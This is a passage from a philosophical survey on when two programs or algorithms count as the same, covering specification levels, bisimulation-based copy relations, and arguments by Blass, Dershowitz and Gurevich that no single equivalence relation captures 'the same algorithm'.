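| Software system | The intended task inside the computer | Kruskal's algorithm in place of Prim's |
| Software application | The intended behaviour towards the user, on a given kind of machine | A different task inside the computer |
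| Software product | The intended effects in the world, using a given kind of machine | A new user interface |

On this account, Word stays the same because "Word" usually names a product. Wang and colleagues can also explain what is right in Irmak's remark that software may change its algorithm, since the software system survives such a change but the program does not. They distinguish a revision, in which new code replaces the old, from a variant, which exists alongside the original. If MST-Finder A and MST-Finder B use different algorithms at the same time, they must be two systems, because one thing cannot have incompatible properties at once.

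Wang and colleagues disagree with Irmak about some cases. Irmak is inclined to count Word for the Mac and Word for the PC as one piece of software with two algorithms. Wang and colleagues count them as two products because their makers intend them for different machines. They also disagree with Irmak about when software ceases to exist. Irmak thinks a single surviving disc is enough to keep a program in existence, even if nobody remembers the program. Wang and colleagues think that software made for public use needs a community that can recognise what it is for. They give the example of ELIZA, an early conversation program whose author, Joseph Weizenbaum, has died. In their view, ELIZA still exists because people can reconstruct his intentions from the code and documents. If no such people were left, it would cease to exist, even if the disc were intact.

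### Whether this gives a test of sameness

On both accounts, software does not depend on any particular machine. If the laptop with the factorial program is destroyed, the program survives on the phone, on paper, or in the programmer's memory. Wang and colleagues, however, tie applications and products to a particular kind of machine, though not programs or software systems. If the programmer releases her factorial calculator separately for Intel laptops and ARM phones, she has made one program and two products. So the artifact that best explains why Word stays the same over the decades does not carry over from one kind of machine to another.

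The five artifacts organize the question better than Irmak's single one, but except for code, Wang and colleagues mostly explain how to tell when an artifact has ended. A program stops being the same program when its makers stop intending the same algorithm. This doesn't mean that any two programs with the same intended algorithm are one program. Two strangers might each write a program that uses Prim's algorithm, and Wang and colleagues don't say whether the result is one program or two. If it is two, something besides intention has to distinguish them, probably their histories, and that brings back the difficulties with Irmak's requirement of a shared origin.

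Wang and colleagues write that Word's requirements have evolved along with its code, but that it still meets "the same core requirements". Somebody has to decide which requirements are core. If they are as broad as "helps people write documents", they cannot distinguish Word from its competitors, and if they are as narrow as the feature list of 1983, Word ended long ago. In practice, the company and its customers decide this as they go along, which is reasonable for a product because its existence depends on them anyway.

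Irmak's test would be a strange way to settle whether two systems have the same experience. His two programmers could run identical instructions on identical computers, and by his test they would still be running different software because one of them works for a company. A computational functionalist has no reason to expect the two computers to differ in consciousness. Brains are also a problem for Irmak's test, as they were for Abbott's border. Nobody programmed the brain, so by his test a brain and a computer could never run the same software. They could share an algorithm, which Irmak distinguishes from software.

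## The view that sameness is fixed level by level

Wang and colleagues list five artifacts and say what changes each can survive. Raymond Turner and Giuseppe Primiero also divide software into layers, but they focus more on how the layers relate, holding that each sets a standard for the one below it. Two systems can meet the same standard at one layer and differ at another, so nobody can say whether they have the same software without choosing a layer. Primiero and Nicola Angius have turned this idea into a mathematical test.

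### How a specification gets its authority

Turner (2013), in *Programming Languages as Technical Artifacts*, begins with technical artifacts, which are things people make for a purpose, such as kettles and paper clips. An object that does arithmetic by accident isn't a calculator, because nobody made it for that purpose. Turner explains that we describe artifacts by their function and by their structure. A kettle's functional description is that water goes in and boiling water comes out. Its structural description might be that it is made of copper and holds two pints. Turner thinks both descriptions are needed to pick out an artifact, so each pairing of a function with an implementation is a different artifact. Taken strictly, this means the factorial programs on the laptop and the phone are two artifacts with the same function.

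Turner's main subject in that paper is programming languages. A language's definition specifies what each construct does, and the compiler and machine carry this out. He writes that individual programs are artifacts too, but only "in an inherited way", because they get their meaning from the language. For example, the text 7 / 2 gives 3 in C and 3.5 in Python 3, so two programs with the same text can do different things.

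Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, uses the greatest common divisor to explain where the standard for a program comes from. The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest number that divides both, so for 12 and 18 it is 6. This definition is only a piece of mathematics until someone gives it authority over a program, which makes it a specification. The program is then wrong if it returns 3 for 12 and 18. In an earlier paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Turner writes that something is a specification "when it is given correctness jurisdiction over an artefact".

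People can also use the same definition in the opposite way. Suppose someone finds the program written on a piece of paper, in a language she doesn't know. She gets a compiler for it, tries a few pairs of numbers, and guesses that the program computes greatest common divisors. If it then returns 3 for 12 and 18, she gives up her guess and leaves the program alone. She was using the definition as a theory of the program. A program matches a theory under the same conditions as it matches a specification, but when the match fails, people revise the theory, whereas they would keep a specification and fix the program.

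This distinction is useful for comparing computers with brains. Turner says that natural objects "just happen" and regards descriptions of their functions as theories. A neuroscientist and a chip designer could therefore write down the same abstract machine, but if the brain or chip didn't match it, the neuroscientist would have to correct the description and the designer would have to correct the chip.

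The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Turner's picture is an idealization. Clients change their minds, and engineers sometimes find that they can't afford to build what a specification requires, or that the laws of physics rule it out. They then give up the specification, even though it was supposed to determine what they built.

Two programs can meet the same specification and still give different outputs. If the specification is "given a whole number greater than 1, return one of its prime factors", one program may return 2 for 12 and another 3, and both are correct. Turner's condition for the greatest common divisor requires only that any number the program returns be the right one, so a program that never returned anything would also satisfy it. Sharing a specification can therefore be a looser relation than weak equivalence.

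### Primiero's six levels

Turner applies the pairing of function and structure all the way down a computing system. The source code is structure from the point of view of the algorithm, because it is what carries the algorithm out. From the point of view of the machine code it is function, because it states what the machine code must do. Primiero's six levels form a chain of such pairs, and each level leaves room for choice at the next:

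| Level | One choice | Another choice that would serve the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Find out in how many orders six books can stand on a shelf | (There is no level above) |
| Specification | Given a whole number, return its factorial | Given a list of titles, return the number of possible orders |
| Algorithm | Multiply upwards from 1 | Multiply downwards from the number |
| Source code | A text in Pascal | A text in C |
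| Machine code | Instructions for an Intel processor | Instructions for an ARM processor |
| Execution | A run on one laptop | A run on another laptop with the same instruction set |

Even one machine can run the same program several times at once. In *Problems in the Ontology of Computer Programs*, Eden and Turner (2007) list the processes running on a Windows XP computer, two of which came from a single file called svchost.exe.

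The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how Primiero uses the levels to distinguish several ways a system can be correct. A system is functionally correct if it does what the specification requires, procedurally correct if it does what the algorithm requires, and executionally correct if it properly executes the program on its hardware. Suppose the owner of the books asks for a program that multiplies upwards from 1, and the programmer gives her a table of stored answers. The table returns 720 for 6, so it is functionally correct, but it is procedurally incorrect because it doesn't multiply anything.

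Primiero also lets implementation hold between any level and any higher one, so one run implements some machine code, a source text, an algorithm and a specification at once. We can therefore compare two runs at any of these levels, and they may match at one level but not at another. The levels don't form a single scale from loose to strict. Angius and Primiero (2020), in *Infringing Software Property Rights*, note that identical source texts can produce different machine code, as with the laptop and the phone. Conversely, renaming a variable or deleting a comment changes the source text, but the compiler will often produce the same instructions.

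### Matching systems step by step

To say when two systems match, Angius and Primiero describe each one as a transition system, which is a set of states with steps between them. Some states are starting points, and some may be end points. Labels record what is true in each state and what happens at each step.

Their later paper, *Copying Safety and Liveness Properties of Computational Artefacts*, gives the example of the control software for a microwave oven. A transition system with six states describes everything the software may do. The states have labels such as "off, closed", "on, closed" and "on, closed, wave", where "wave" means that the oven is producing microwaves. Each run of the software is one path through the system, such as the path from "off, closed" to "on, closed", then to "on, closed, wave", and back the same way.

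Angius and Primiero compare transition systems by means of bisimulation, a standard notion in theoretical computer science. A bisimulation pairs the states of one system with the states of another so that:

1. every starting state in either system has a partner among the starting states of the other;
2. partners have the same labels; and
3. whenever one partner can take a step, the other can take a step as well, and the two states they reach are also partners.

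Two systems are bisimilar if such a pairing exists. This requires more than having the same possible histories. Two drinks machines, for example, might each take a coin and then serve either tea or coffee. In the first machine, both drinks are still available after the coin drops. In the second, the coin trips one of two levers at random, which leaves only one drink available. Both machines have the same possible histories, coin then tea and coin then coffee. But they are not bisimilar, because only the first has a state after the coin drops from which either drink can follow.

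Bisimulation is an equivalence relation, so it can serve as Frege's R. It also comes close to satisfying the principle that identical things share all their properties. Bisimilar systems share every property that can be stated in a certain temporal logic, which is a formal language for claims about what happens at some or all points of a run. One such claim is that the oven shows an error whenever it is on with its door open. But this logic cannot describe how many milliseconds a step takes or how much power it uses, so bisimilar systems can differ in both.

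Bisimulation also has a practical advantage. A computer can check fairly quickly whether two finite transition systems are bisimilar, while checking only whether they have the same histories is much harder in general.

Angius and Primiero claim that bisimulation is unique in the sense their conditions require, because any rival relation would depend on it or be equivalent to it. This seems too strong, since "has the same possible histories" is also an equivalence relation and gives a different answer about the drinks machines. In their later paper, they acknowledge that other relations could express sameness of behaviour and say they keep bisimulation because it is among the most studied.

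### Identity and three kinds of copy

Angius and Primiero use these ideas to define four relations:

| Relation | When it holds | Symmetric? | Transitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | An artefact and itself, at one time | Yes | Yes |
| Exact copy | Two artefacts with all and only the same behaviours | Yes | Yes |
| Inexact copy | The copy has all the behaviours of the original, and may have more | No | Yes |
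| Approximate copy | The two artefacts share some behaviours | Yes | No |

They define identity and exact copying by bisimulation. For inexact copying they use simulation, which is the same kind of matching in only one direction. The copy can imitate every step of the original, but the original may be unable to imitate every step of the copy. For an approximate copy, one system must be able to imitate at least one path of the other.

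The microwave example illustrates each kind of copy. Duplicating the "on" and "cooking" states in the diagram produces an exact copy, because the extra states add no new behaviour. Adding a step that lets the user open the door when the oven is on but not cooking produces an inexact copy. Removing the error states and adding a light that comes on when the door opens produces an approximate copy, which still shares the ordinary cooking run with the original.

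These differences can affect safety. Suppose the original software never produces microwaves while the door is open. An exact copy won't either, but an inexact copy might, because one of its extra steps could open the door during cooking. Angius and Primiero conclude that inexact and approximate copies need separate checking.

Approximate copying is not transitive, because a system can share one behaviour with one system and a different behaviour with another. For example, one calculator might add and multiply, a second multiply and divide, and a third divide and take square roots. The first and second share multiplication, and the second and third share division, but the first and third share no operation. So neither approximate nor inexact copying can sort programs into the non-overlapping classes that Frege's pattern requires.

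The bisimulation test can't be used to determine whether we have one artefact or two, because a system is bisimilar both to itself and to its exact copies. We still have to count the physical realisations.

The definition also does not establish who copied whom. Irmak's company programmer and student would have exact copies of the same program even though neither had seen the other's work. If a company makes a free trial version by removing the save button from its full program, the definition makes the full program the inexact copy, even though the trial was made from it, because the full program has all the trial's behaviours and one more. Angius and Primiero accept that their relations leave out the intention to copy, and that a court would need to know which artefact was the model.

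### The factorial program in Pascal and C

Angius and Primiero illustrate their approach with two factorial programs. The first is in Pascal, shown here with added comments in curly brackets:

```
PROGRAM factorial(input, output);
VAR i, n, f: 0..maxint;
BEGIN
  read(n);           { the number the user enters }
  i := 0;            { the counter }
  f := 1;            { the running product }
  WHILE i < n DO
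    BEGIN
      i := i + 1;    { count up first }
      f := f * i     { then multiply }
    END;
  write(f)           { print the answer }
END.
```

The second is in C. The printed version uses a variable called fact that it never declares, and it has no line to print the answer. With f in place of fact, and the missing output line and the usual first line of a C program added, it becomes:

```
#include <stdio.h>

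int main(void) {
    int i, n, f = 1;
    scanf("%i", &n);
    for (i = 1; i <= n; i++)
        f = f * i;
    printf("%i\n", f);
    return 0;
}
```

Angius and Primiero draw one transition system for the factorial function, with eight states and steps such as "i := 0", "i := i + 1" and "f := f * i". They write that executions of the Pascal and C programs both correspond to paths through it, and that the C program is in some sense a copy of the Pascal one. A step-by-step check, which they don't give, shows that the Pascal program adds 1 to i before it multiplies, while the C program multiplies first. The C program also never sets i to 0, so if we take the labels literally, its runs are not paths through the system.

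Whether the programs match depends on which steps we count. Here is what happens when someone enters 3:

| Steps that count | Pascal | C | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every assignment to i or f | i=0, f=1, i=1, f=1, i=2, f=2, i=3, f=6 | f=1, i=1, f=1, i=2, f=2, i=3, f=6, i=4 | No |
| Input, the result of each multiplication, and output | read 3; 1, 2, 6; write 6 | read 3; 1, 2, 6; write 6 | Yes |
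| Input and output only | read 3; write 6 | read 3; write 6 | Yes |

The two lists in the first row are identical except for the first assignment in the Pascal list and the last one in the C list. But bisimulation requires every visible step to match, so the programs fail the test. To get a match, we have to redraw both transition systems so that each step is an event we have decided to count. The second row then matches for every whole number from zero up, as long as the machine can hold the answer. Negative numbers would need a separate decision, because the C program prints 1 for −3, whereas the Pascal program's variables aren't allowed to hold −3.

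We can compare the other factorial programs from earlier in the same way. Given 3, the original loop counts down and gets the products 3 and 6, so it doesn't match the Pascal program in the second row. In the third row, both it and the table of stored answers match. The self-calling version gets 2 and 6 because it skips the multiplication by 1. If we count only the multiplications that change the running product, the self-calling version matches the Pascal loop, but the countdown loop still doesn't.

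Turner suggests a test that ignores the steps between start and finish. Two programs are equivalent if, for all states s and s′, the first takes the machine from s to s′ exactly when the second does. We still have to decide what to include in the state. Given 3, the Pascal program finishes with i at 3 and the C program with i at 4, so they are equivalent only if we leave i out.

The choice of steps also affects which programs have the same algorithm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Primiero proposes in later work that two machines implement the same algorithm if and only if the abstract machines that interpret their programs are bisimilar. By this criterion, the Pascal and C programs have the same algorithm if only the products count as steps, but different algorithms if every change to i counts as a step. Critics object that step-by-step matching is too strict, and the first row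 of the table shows why someone might think so.

Angius and Primiero use "specification" more narrowly than Turner does. For Turner, "return the factorial" is a complete specification, and all of these programs meet it. The transition system that Angius and Primiero call a specification includes a counter and a rule for when to increase it. Most programmers would probably call this an algorithm. So when Angius and Primiero say that two programs are exact copies because they have the same specification, they are claiming much more than that the programs do the same job.

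### The assumption that hardware obeys

So far the test has compared descriptions. To apply it to physical machines, Angius and Primiero assume that every implementation always behaves exactly as specified.

Angius and Primiero have several reasons for comparing specifications and assuming that the machines follow them. Real machines are unreliable and their environments keep changing, and they think an account of identity and copying should start by setting these problems aside. They also distrust comparisons of observed behaviour, because some of what a machine does may depend on its surroundings. Watching two machines behave alike for a while doesn't show that they always will. The assumption also protects the logic of the test from Wiggins's problem of artefacts that gradually break down, which cannot arise if no machine ever malfunctions.

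These are good reasons for a first analysis, but they exclude hardware by stipulation. Suppose the laptop's damaged processor returns 119 for the factorial of 5, while the phone returns 120. The specifications still match, so by this test the devices hold exact copies, even though their actual runs differ. Real processors do sometimes depart from their specifications. The test can't be used as evidence that hardware makes no difference to what software a machine runs, because it assumes this.

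Turner is more cautious about the physical side. A mathematician can prove that an abstract program meets its specification, but running the program also tests the compiler, the operating system and the processor. Turner says the programmer can assume the rest of the system works and treat the result as a test of the program. But some of the supporting system will always be physical, and only experiment can show whether it behaves correctly.

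One could drop the assumption and draw a transition system of what each machine actually does. The damaged laptop and the phone would then not match, which seems right. But before drawing the system, someone has to say which physical conditions of the machine count as which states.

### Naming the level and the steps

The strongest version of this view does not claim that bisimulation picks out the one true meaning of "same program". It says that the phrase becomes well defined once someone names a level and a set of observable steps:

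x and y have the same software, at level L and with observable steps O, if and only if the transition systems that describe them at L are bisimilar when only the steps in O are visible.

Once L and O are fixed, this is an equivalence relation, so it satisfies Frege's pattern. As with Moor's boundary, two programmers can give different answers and both be right, for example if one counts only the products in the Pascal and C programs and the other counts every assignment. Firefox 6.0.1 and 6.0.2 may serve the same intention, but they differ at any level where the two repaired bugs show up.

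Some choices of O are useless. If no steps are visible, a chess program and a word processor that can both run forever may count as the same software. Angius and Primiero's condition that R must fail to hold between at least one pair of things rules out the worst cases, but it leaves many choices open.

The test also applies to brains, because it compares two descriptions regardless of which is authoritative. A neuroscientist's theory of a brain could be bisimilar to a designer's specification for a chip. But the brain has no specification that determines which of its steps count. A functionalist who thinks the brain and the chip would have the same experience has to choose the level and the steps on other grounds, and the choice matters because the two may match under a coarse description but not under a finer one.

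Engineers can usually decide more easily whether two programs are the same, because the specification determines which differences matter. A teacher who wants only the factorial can use any of the programs, since only the input and output are relevant. If she wants her class to see the products build up as 1, 2, 6 and 24, the countdown loop is the wrong program, even though its final answer is correct.

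## The view that no one test of sameness fits every purpose

Angius and Primiero's test gives a definite answer once someone has chosen a level and decided which steps count. At the level of the algorithm, nobody has found a choice that everyone accepts. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* that nobody will, because "the same algorithm" doesn't refer to any single way of sorting programs into classes.

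Blass and colleagues were answering the logician Richard Shore, who had asked for a formal definition of an algorithm in a panel discussion on the future of logic. Shore wanted a precise equivalence relation specifying when two programs express the same algorithm and don't merely compute the same function. An algorithm could then be a class of equivalent programs, much as each of Frege's directions corresponds to a class of parallel lines. Shore called the problem "probably pie-in-the-sky", and Blass and colleagues set out to show that he was right.

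"When Are Two Algorithms the Same?" argues that competent people disagree about which programs express the same algorithm, that one person's answer changes with her purpose, and that chains of trivial changes can connect algorithms that are clearly different. The paper considers only simple programs, which run one step at a time, do a limited amount of work in each step and take no new input while running. This strengthens the argument, since a test of sameness that worked for all programs would also have to work for these.

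### Three versions of Euclid's algorithm

Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In the version that people usually give today, one divides the larger number by the smaller, then divides the smaller number by the remainder, and continues until a division leaves no remainder. The last divisor is the answer. For 50 and 18:

50 = 2 × 18 + 14

18 = 1 × 14 + 4

14 = 3 × 4 + 2

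4 = 2 × 2 + 0

The greatest common divisor of 50 and 18 is 2. A variant of Euclid's algorithm replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple. The multiple of 18 nearest to 50 is 54, which is 4 away. Next, 18 is halfway between 16 and 20, both multiples of 4, so the distance is 2 (the rule in the paper picks the lower multiple). Finally, 4 is a multiple of 2, so the answer is again 2. Another version, closer to what Euclid wrote, uses only subtraction, repeatedly taking the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal.

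| Version | Results for 50 and 18 | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary remainders | 14, 4, 2, 0 | 4 |
| Distance to the nearest multiple | 4, 2, 0 | 3 |
| Repeated subtraction | 32, 14, 4, 10, 6, 2, 2 | 7 |

All three give 2, and mathematicians call them all Euclid's algorithm. But there are reasons to count them as different. Subtraction takes longer, and a child who hasn't learned to divide can still do it. The two versions with remainders share only their first pair of numbers (50 and 18) and their last (4 and 2). A test that matches runs step by step, such as bisimulation, would separate them if it counted every step, so mathematicians' ordinary use of the name is looser than such a test.

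Blass and colleagues also describe a procedure that they think really does differ from Euclid's algorithm. It keeps the two original numbers and tests one candidate after another, starting with one of the two. If a candidate leaves a remainder when it divides either original number, that remainder becomes the next candidate. Suppose the original numbers are 18 and 50. If the procedure starts from 18 and always tries dividing 18 before 50, its candidates are 18, 14, 4 and 2, the same as the divisors in the usual version of Euclid's algorithm. If it starts from 50 and tries dividing 50 first, it reaches 8 where the usual version reaches 4. So a match in the visible numbers on one input doesn't show that two programs work by the same idea. Blass and colleagues think this procedure and Euclid's rest on different ideas, but they don't promise that "the same idea" has a clear meaning.

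The choice of machine can also hide a difference. Suppose a programmer writes the division and subtraction versions for a simple Turing machine that represents 5 as five strokes. The natural way to divide on this machine is to subtract repeatedly, so she may write the same program for both versions. If the versions are different algorithms, that program expresses both, and it is no longer clear that every program expresses the same algorithm as itself. She could keep the versions distinct by converting the numbers to decimal and doing long division, but then she would have to decide whether the conversion is part of the algorithm and justify choosing decimal over binary.

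Blass and colleagues therefore write their examples in a notation called abstract state machines, which lets a programmer treat division as a single step. This fits Pylyshyn's point that an algorithm presupposes some set of basic operations.

### Disagreement and purpose

If one person invents an algorithm and another modifies it, the inventor is more likely to say that the two versions are the same algorithm. But people can also disagree when they have nothing to gain from the answer. Quicksort sorts a list by choosing one item, called the pivot, putting smaller items before it and larger items after it, and then doing the same with each part. A programmer might always use the first item as the pivot, pick one at random, or take the middle value of three items. It isn't obvious whether these are three algorithms or one.

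Bergstra and Middelburg (2014) reply in *On Algorithmic Equivalence of Instruction Sequences for Computing Bit String Functions* that disagreement is a weak argument, because it is inevitable until someone gives a precise definition. The history of computability gives this some support. Before the 1930s, mathematicians had only an informal idea of a computable function. Turing and others then gave definitions that looked very different but turned out to cover the same functions, which persuaded most people that the definitions were right.

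One person's judgment of sameness can also change with her purpose, which is harder to explain away. Suppose one program decodes a long message and another counts the words in it. A programmer could combine them by storing the whole decoded message and then counting. Or she could rerun the decoder from the beginning each time the counter needs another character, and keep only that character. The first method can be fast, but it needs room for the whole message. The second needs very little memory, but a message twice as long takes about four times as long to process. This difference may determine whether the program runs at all on a device with little memory, but on a large computer the same programmer might call it an implementation detail.

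A mathematician who wants to extend Euclid's algorithm from numbers to polynomials may not care about time or memory. She needs each division to leave a remainder smaller than the divisor, where "smaller" for polynomials means having a lower highest power. She has good reason to say that the same algorithm works in both cases, but someone who has to program the two kinds of division has good reason to count two algorithms.

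By itself, this shows only that different purposes call for different relations of sameness. "The same algorithm" could still be well defined once we know the purpose, just as "the same software" was well defined once we knew where Moor's boundary lay. Blass and colleagues therefore fix one person and one purpose, and ask whether even that person's judgments form an equivalence relation.

### From six lookups to sixty-three

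Their main example is a program that stores 63 yes-or-no values in a branching tree. The tree has one value at the top and 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the levels below. The program looks up the top value and uses it to choose which of the two values below to look up next, and so on. After six lookups it reaches one of 64 possible results.

A second program looks up all 63 values first, then finds the result in a table with 2⁶³ rows, one for each possible combination of values. The two programs always give the same result, but it would be reasonable to call them different algorithms because one does much more work.

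Between them is a series of programs, one for each number k from 1 to 63. Each looks up the first k values, starting from the top of the tree, and uses a table with 2ᵏ rows to find the path as far as those values determine it. It then looks up the remaining values one at a time, as it needs them. The original program is the case where k is 1, and the program that looks up everything first is the case where k is 63. These are the figures for the cases in which the first k values fill complete levels of the tree:

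| Values looked up at the start (k) | Values looked up in total | Rows in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 7 | 10 | 128 |
| 15 | 17 | 32,768 |
| 31 | 32 | About 2.1 billion |
| 63 | 63 | About 9.2 quintillion |

The programs for k = 20 and k = 21 differ only in whether they look up one particular value at the start or wait to see if they need it. Blass and colleagues think someone could reasonably regard this as a minor difference in bookkeeping. But if she says the same about every pair of neighbouring programs, and her relation is an equivalence relation, she must accept that the first and last programs express the same algorithm. To deny this, she must either identify a neighbouring pair where the algorithm changes or admit that her relation isn't transitive, in which case it cannot serve as Frege's R.

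One might object that these changes aren't trivial, because each doubles the size of the table. The last one adds more than four quintillion rows, which would matter to anyone who had to store the table.

Another of their examples avoids this problem. When Blass sorts exam papers alphabetically, he divides them into stacks of three to five papers. He sorts each stack by inserting papers one at a time, then merges the sorted stacks in pairs. He chose these limits for convenience, and using stacks of four to seven papers would hardly be a new method. But if he raises the limits far enough, all the papers go into one stack, and he is using insertion sort. If he lowers them until each stack has one paper, he is using mergesort, and insertion sort and mergesort are standard examples of different algorithms.

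Even renaming variables can produce such a chain. Most people would say that new names don't change an algorithm. But if the names grow until each is as long as *War and Peace*, a compiler has to do a lot of work to tell them apart, and eventually it will crash.

These chains resemble the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. The word "heap" is vague, but a builders' merchant could still define a heap as at least 10,000 grains. Similarly, a programmer could stipulate that the algorithm changes when k reaches 20. The resulting equivalence relation would be precise but arbitrary, and Shore wanted one that captures what people already mean. The chains are good evidence that no equivalence relation does this, but they don't show that a precise one would be useless.

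Blass and colleagues mention the mathematician Petr Vopěnka's less arbitrary way to deal with the chains. His version of set theory lets us treat a relation as transitive over a "feasible" number of links without having to accept the conclusion at the end of a very long chain. This fits how people judge the examples, but such a relation no longer sorts programs into classes in Frege's way.

### Algorithms as equations

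Several researchers have nevertheless proposed precise accounts of sameness. Moschovakis's objection to identifying algorithms with machines came up earlier, and Moschovakis (2000), in *What Is an Algorithm?*, develops his alternative, in which an algorithm is given by a system of recursive equations, meaning equations that define a function partly in terms of itself. For mergesort, the main equation has two cases:

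sort(u) = u, if the list u has at most one item;

sort(u) = merge(sort(first half of u), sort(second half of u)), otherwise.

Another equation defines "merge", which combines two sorted lists by repeatedly taking the smaller of their first items. Many different machines carry out mergesort. One sorts the first half of the list before the second, another starts with the second half, and a third sorts both at once. It is hard to say what makes these machines equivalent except that they all implement mergesort, which is what we wanted to explain.

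Moschovakis also points out that people prove facts about mergesort without choosing any of these machines. They can show from the equations alone that sorting n items takes at most n × log₂ n comparisons, or 24 for eight items. The proof doesn't depend on which half the machine sorts first, so he takes it to be about what the equations define rather than any one machine.

He counts two systems as the same algorithm if they differ only in the order of their equations or in having exact structural copies of the same parts. This is an equivalence relation, so it avoids the problem with chains. But it seems to divide algorithms more finely than ordinary usage does. The division and subtraction versions of Euclid's algorithm have different equations:

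gcd(x, y) = x, if x divides y; otherwise gcd(remainder of y ÷ x, x).

gcd(x, y) = x, if x = y; gcd(x, y − x), if x < y; gcd(x − y, y), if y < x.

By Moschovakis's criterion these are two algorithms, even though mathematicians call both of them Euclid's.

*A Behavioural Theory of Recursive Algorithms* (2020) objects that the equations don't specify how to compute a particular value, because they leave open what controls the order of the work. *Elementary Recursive Algorithms*, which defends the equational view, concedes that this "lack of specificity" is "surely a weakness". It is probably an advantage for someone who cares only about mergesort's general properties, but someone who needs to know whether two processors can share the work will want the algorithm to include how they do it.

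### Choosing among relations

Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, defines an algorithm as the set of all programs that express it, and compares this with Frege's definition of 42 as the class of all sets with 42 members. He proposes several changes to a program that leave its algorithm the same, such as reversing the order of two unrelated tasks or writing out the last round of a loop separately after the loop. But he calls the choice of which programs count as expressing the same algorithm "a subjective decision" and expects other people to add or remove rules for different purposes.

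Blass and colleagues discussed an early version of this paper and criticised the choice as subjective. Yanofsky (2010), in *Galois Theory of Algorithms*, replies by studying many possible choices together. He considers ways of swapping programs for others that compute the same function. Each collection of allowed swaps gives its own way of sorting programs into algorithms. Allowing more swaps leaves fewer algorithms, from one for each program when no swaps are allowed to one for each function when all are. Yanofsky proves these results only for programs that build functions from a few simple operations, and such programs cannot express every computable function.

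This approach also lets us compare the choices. Suppose a programmer replaces one part of a large program with another that expresses the same algorithm. She would probably expect the whole program to express the same algorithm as before. Some relations guarantee this, but Yanofsky doesn't require all of them to. Someone who builds programs from interchangeable parts therefore has a reason to prefer the relations that do. But this reason comes from her purpose, so Yanofsky's reply largely concedes the point to Blass and colleagues. He gives a precise account of each notion of sameness and leaves Shore's single notion aside.

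Bergstra and Middelburg look for one good relation by limiting the programs. Theirs take a fixed number of bits as input and give a fixed number of bits as output. They can read and set registers (stores that each hold one bit), jump forward, and stop. Bergstra and Middelburg count two such programs as the same algorithm if:

1. they produce the same behaviour when they run;
2. they differ only in swapping the roles of 0 and 1 in a register used for intermediate results;
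3. they differ only in which registers they use for intermediate results; or
4. they differ only in the order of two neighbouring instructions whose order never matters.

They then make the relation transitive by definition, so any chain of such changes also preserves the algorithm. Bergstra and Middelburg prove that programs related in this way always compute the same function in the same number of steps, which avoids the trouble that Blass and colleagues describe. No chain of permitted changes can turn a program that does six lookups into one that does 63. The decision-tree chain would presumably fail at its first change, since looking up two values at the start sometimes means seven lookups instead of six.

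Bergstra and Middelburg also tried a looser relation, which compares only what two programs do on inputs that can actually occur, but they rejected it because of cases like this one. A program checks whether a given assignment of truth values makes a logical formula true, and outputs 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A second program is the same except that it outputs 0 wherever the first would output 1. If the formula can never be true, the two programs behave identically on every input, even though the second would output 0 whatever the test showed. Bergstra and Middelburg find it inconceivable that anyone would call these the same algorithm, because an algorithm can provide for cases that never arise.

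They don't claim to have fully captured the ordinary notion. They are unsure, for example, whether removing an instruction that has no effect on the result changes the algorithm. They propose that there may be a family of relations, each capturing sameness to some degree. This narrows their disagreement with Blass and colleagues mostly to whether an imperfect relation is worth having, and they make a good case that it is for a small class of programs.

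Unlike the definitions of a computable function, these definitions don't agree. Moschovakis ignores which half of a list a machine sorts first, Yanofsky leaves open the rules for what counts as the same, and Bergstra and Middelburg require the same number of steps. Precise definitions have not brought people closer to a single notion, so the argument from disagreement is stronger than Bergstra and Middelburg allow.

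### Measuring distance between programs

One could also stop asking whether two programs are the same and ask how far apart they are. Doubrovinski (2026), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, considers rules that can rewrite any program whatever without changing the function it computes. A rule that renames variables is simple, because a short program can carry it out. To get from one program to another, we may need a chain of rules, and Doubrovinski measures a chain by its most complicated rule:

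the distance from program x to program y = the complexity of the hardest rule in the easiest chain from x to y.

The complexity of a rule is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that describes it.

Doubrovinski proves that for any function there are programs as far apart as one likes, so a few simple rules cannot connect all programs for the same function. Suppose we add a second program to the first as an inactive comment, one character at a time, and then flip a switch that makes the comment active and the original inactive. Flipping the switch is safe only when both parts compute the same function, and no general procedure can check this. Since a rule has to be safe for every program, one that flips the switch in a particular case needs information about that case built in, which can make the rule complicated.

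Under this measure, small changes don't add up. If x is at distance 5 from y, and y is at distance 8 from z, then x is at most 8 from z. So if we count programs as the same when their distance is within a chosen threshold, sameness is transitive even across a chain of changes, which makes it an equivalence relation (ignoring a small constant).

One short rule covers every link in the chain of decision-tree programs. It rewrites the program for k as the program for k + 1 and leaves all other programs alone. The first and last programs are therefore surprisingly close, no further apart than the complexity of that rule. Someone who thinks that six lookups and 63 lookups are clearly different algorithms will conclude that this distance measures something other than the difference between algorithms, perhaps how hard it is to explain why two programs agree.

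Someone also has to choose the threshold. Blass and colleagues had already compared their problem with sorting data into clusters, where the best grouping depends on its purpose even when the distances between items are known. Doubrovinski leaves open whether his distance is the only reasonable one. It gives a precise meaning to how similar two programs are, but he proves that, for any function defined on infinitely many inputs, no procedure can compute the distance or even estimate it within a fixed factor.

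### How far the argument reaches

Blass and colleagues' argument is about algorithms, and it doesn't count against every kind of sameness in software. We can compare two source texts character by character, or two machine-code files bit by bit. We can also ignore spaces or comments, and the comparison is still precise if we say so. A long chain of edits can turn one text into a very different one, but each edit already produces a different text. The argument is a problem for anyone who needs "the same algorithm" to name one relation, including functionalists who tie consciousness to the algorithm.

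Weak equivalence, or having the same input-output function, is also a precise relation if we add that the two programs must fail to give an output for the same inputs. But Yanofsky notes that it is undecidable in general, so no procedure can correctly tell, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function.

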